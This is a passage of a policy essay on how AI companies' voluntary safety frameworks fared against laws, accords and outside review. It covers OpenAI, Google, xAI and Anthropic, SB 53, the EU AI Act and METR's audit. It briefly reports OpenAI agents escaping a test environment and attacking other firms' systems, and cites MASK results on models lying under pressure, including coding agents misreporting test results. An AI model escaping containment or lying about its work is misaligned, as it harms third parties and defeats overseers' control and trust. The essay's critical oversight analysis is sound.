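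OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, the promise was poor because the safeguard depended on a condition that the company couldn't reliably detect. It might never have applied, however capable the models became. Anthropic had been similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and acted as if it had. A company can decide in advance what it will do when its tests are inconclusive, and critics can then check whether it did so.

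The dispute with Google was about a missing evaluation. Google had promised to evaluate any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent and the previous Deep Think about 45 per cent, so the update nearly doubled Deep Think's score.

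When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

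If so, people used a frontier model for seven days without a published evaluation of it. That isn't long, and Google may well have run its tests before the launch. But outsiders had no way to tell whether Google had skipped a test or was only late in publishing the results.

xAI's rule was much clearer because it contained a number. The company published a framework consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller one that August. In the fuller version, it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it says when someone asks it plainly. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent.

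xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. This isn't absurd, since MASK was not written with programming in mind. But a coding agent often works with little supervision, and one that lies about whether its program passed a test could do a lot of damage. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater with such agents. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier, before it needed one.

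Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, which complied with the rule. However, a company that knows the pass mark can train a model to score just under it without making the model much more honest outside the test.

### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which openly dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher calls the old policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier AI company had made.

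Karnofsky said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found a model had crossed certain thresholds, it might have to slow down while its competitors kept building. He did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

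Karnofsky's worry is serious. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually leave room for judgment, and a researcher who knows that one answer will cost the company billions may start to prefer the other. Anthropic could have relieved this pressure by letting someone with no money at stake decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it made the decision less expensive by dropping the promise.

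The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had expected this. Gallagher quotes their July 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a "vicious cycle", in which weaker commitments speed up AI development and the faster race gives companies a reason to weaken those commitments again.

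Kaplan and these critics largely agree about the race. Kaplan describes what builder A loses if it alone shows restraint, while the critics worry about what builder B will do when A stops.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, objected for a different reason. She thought Anthropic had always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to chatbots' ordinary errors. According to the AI Now Institute, she called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

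As far as is known, Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching a point where the old policy would have required a pause. When it delayed a training run by at least six weeks that November, it was free to choose the length of the delay and the reason for ending it.

### What the law now requires

Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty is called *codification*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have based legal duties for frontier AI on the companies' frameworks.

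| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027, under the terms agreed in December 2025 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models; code signatories do so through a framework |
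| **Serious incidents** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

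On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. A contested case would normally take longer than the four months since then, so it is too early to judge the Commission by its fines. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

In all three places, companies still decide most of the details, including how much risk is too much. According to Gallagher, legislators could pass a law only by working with the industry's existing approach. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has argued that leaving technical rules out of SB 53 made it a better law, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which rules are best.

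But requiring companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 came into force, Anthropic wrote a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore stayed voluntary. Even if the binding framework had included its promise to pause, Anthropic could have dropped it, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

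The Californian fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote, so the maximum fine for one violation was less than half an hour's sales. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would have been about $600 million, or eleven days' sales. In California a company probably has more to fear from the publicity, or from investors who relied on its statements about safety.

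Accountants avoid part of this problem by having someone else write the rules. American companies follow accounting standards set by an independent board, which a federal regulator oversees. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the desired outcomes and competing, government-licensed private bodies would work out the technical requirements. No such system exists, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

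### Has OpenAI broken California's law?

OpenAI also has two documents, its Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework that it published in May 2026 to meet its duty under SB 53. In the second, it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards.

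OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project accused it of violating the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks. But that framework does not cover loss of control, even though OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment that summer and attacked other companies' systems.

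OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations.

The tiers are plainly missing from the public safety reports, but it is less clear that leaving them out is illegal. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case a court would have to decide whether it also had to publish them. It could end much of the dispute by releasing them now. If it never assigned them, its explanation doesn't help much, because it had promised a specific assessment and the law requires it to keep such promises.

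Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A proven breach is more embarrassing because the company chose the rules itself. But the Midas Project can only publicise its findings, because the law leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

### The White House accord

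On September 29, 2026, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that AI executives had signed voluntary standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies expected to review risks internally and bring in outside auditors.

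SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The accord contained four commitments but no dates, as explained by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The government's AI task force met the companies on December 3 and agreed deadlines with them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company announces |
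| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan for technical safety controls | The plan itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

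The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a sensible response to the year's escapes. The dates are also an improvement, because it will soon be clear whether a company has announced its plan.

The accord is much weaker on what happens afterwards. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor. An auditor who checks only whether the company has a safety team and a written standard may achieve as little as the certifiers of chemical plants did.

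Trump's idea that companies will police each other could also conflict with antitrust law. Congress may yet set rules for them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may not welcome one. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

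### What a reviewer found inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives the best idea of what an outside auditor might find. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. The company had concluded that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6.

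Anthropic had counted one missing answer in this survey as a "no". METR also criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions. A bigger problem was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

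In a much deeper investigation that followed, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

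METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate rested partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. That index gave a figure of 1.9, but only 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI itself caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration.

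Outsiders can't fully judge how METR reached its conclusions. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

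That reason is plausible, because a public account of how to speed up AI research would make the race worse. Without such an account, though, readers have to trust METR's judgment on one of the most important questions about the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Unlike METR, a congressional committee could demand the full evidence without agreeing to the company's terms.

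METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers little sense of how close the speed-up was to a factor of 2.

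METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold in the company's own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

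No outsider could have found this by comparing Anthropic's framework with its public report. But METR could do the work only because Anthropic invited it to, and a company with more to hide could decline to invite outsiders.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while "quietly" weakening its pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

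The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a rare coalition. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Max Tegmark signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

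Several signatories had interests that could have biased them. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic that Hendrycks has advised, and Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project. Most of the others had no obvious stake in a competitor.

The charge about self-improving AI is the best supported, since Amodei himself had warned that AI was doing much of the work of building its successors. He would answer that Anthropic can make the technology safer by remaining one of its leading developers. The complaint about weaker pledges is also true, but it is unfair to say the biggest change was made "quietly", since Karnofsky defended it publicly and Kaplan discussed it with TIME.

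The evidence on lobbying is mixed. In October someone leaked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a first draft shows what a company is asking for.

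Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It also disagreed with other large technology companies about a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic was apparently more willing than they were to accept that requirement.

Anthropic defended itself publicly in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September.

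Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the statement passed 1,000 signatures within a week, and that the company raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale ever, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by November 28. There is no good evidence that the statement caused the fall. Investors had already read about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's prospectus, so the critics were not revealing a danger the company had denied.

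The statement also contained no specific demand. In 2018, Google's staff had asked the company to end one contract, so everyone could see when they had succeeded. The critics of Anthropic asked people to "reject its reckless attempt to amass power", which is not something a company can do or refuse to do by a set date. People who want AI built faster and people who want it stopped probably could not have agreed on anything more specific.

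Twelve days later, Amodei announced the training delay and his principles for legislation. He had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the signatories deserve little of the credit. They may have more influence on the people Anthropic wants to hire, since many of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".
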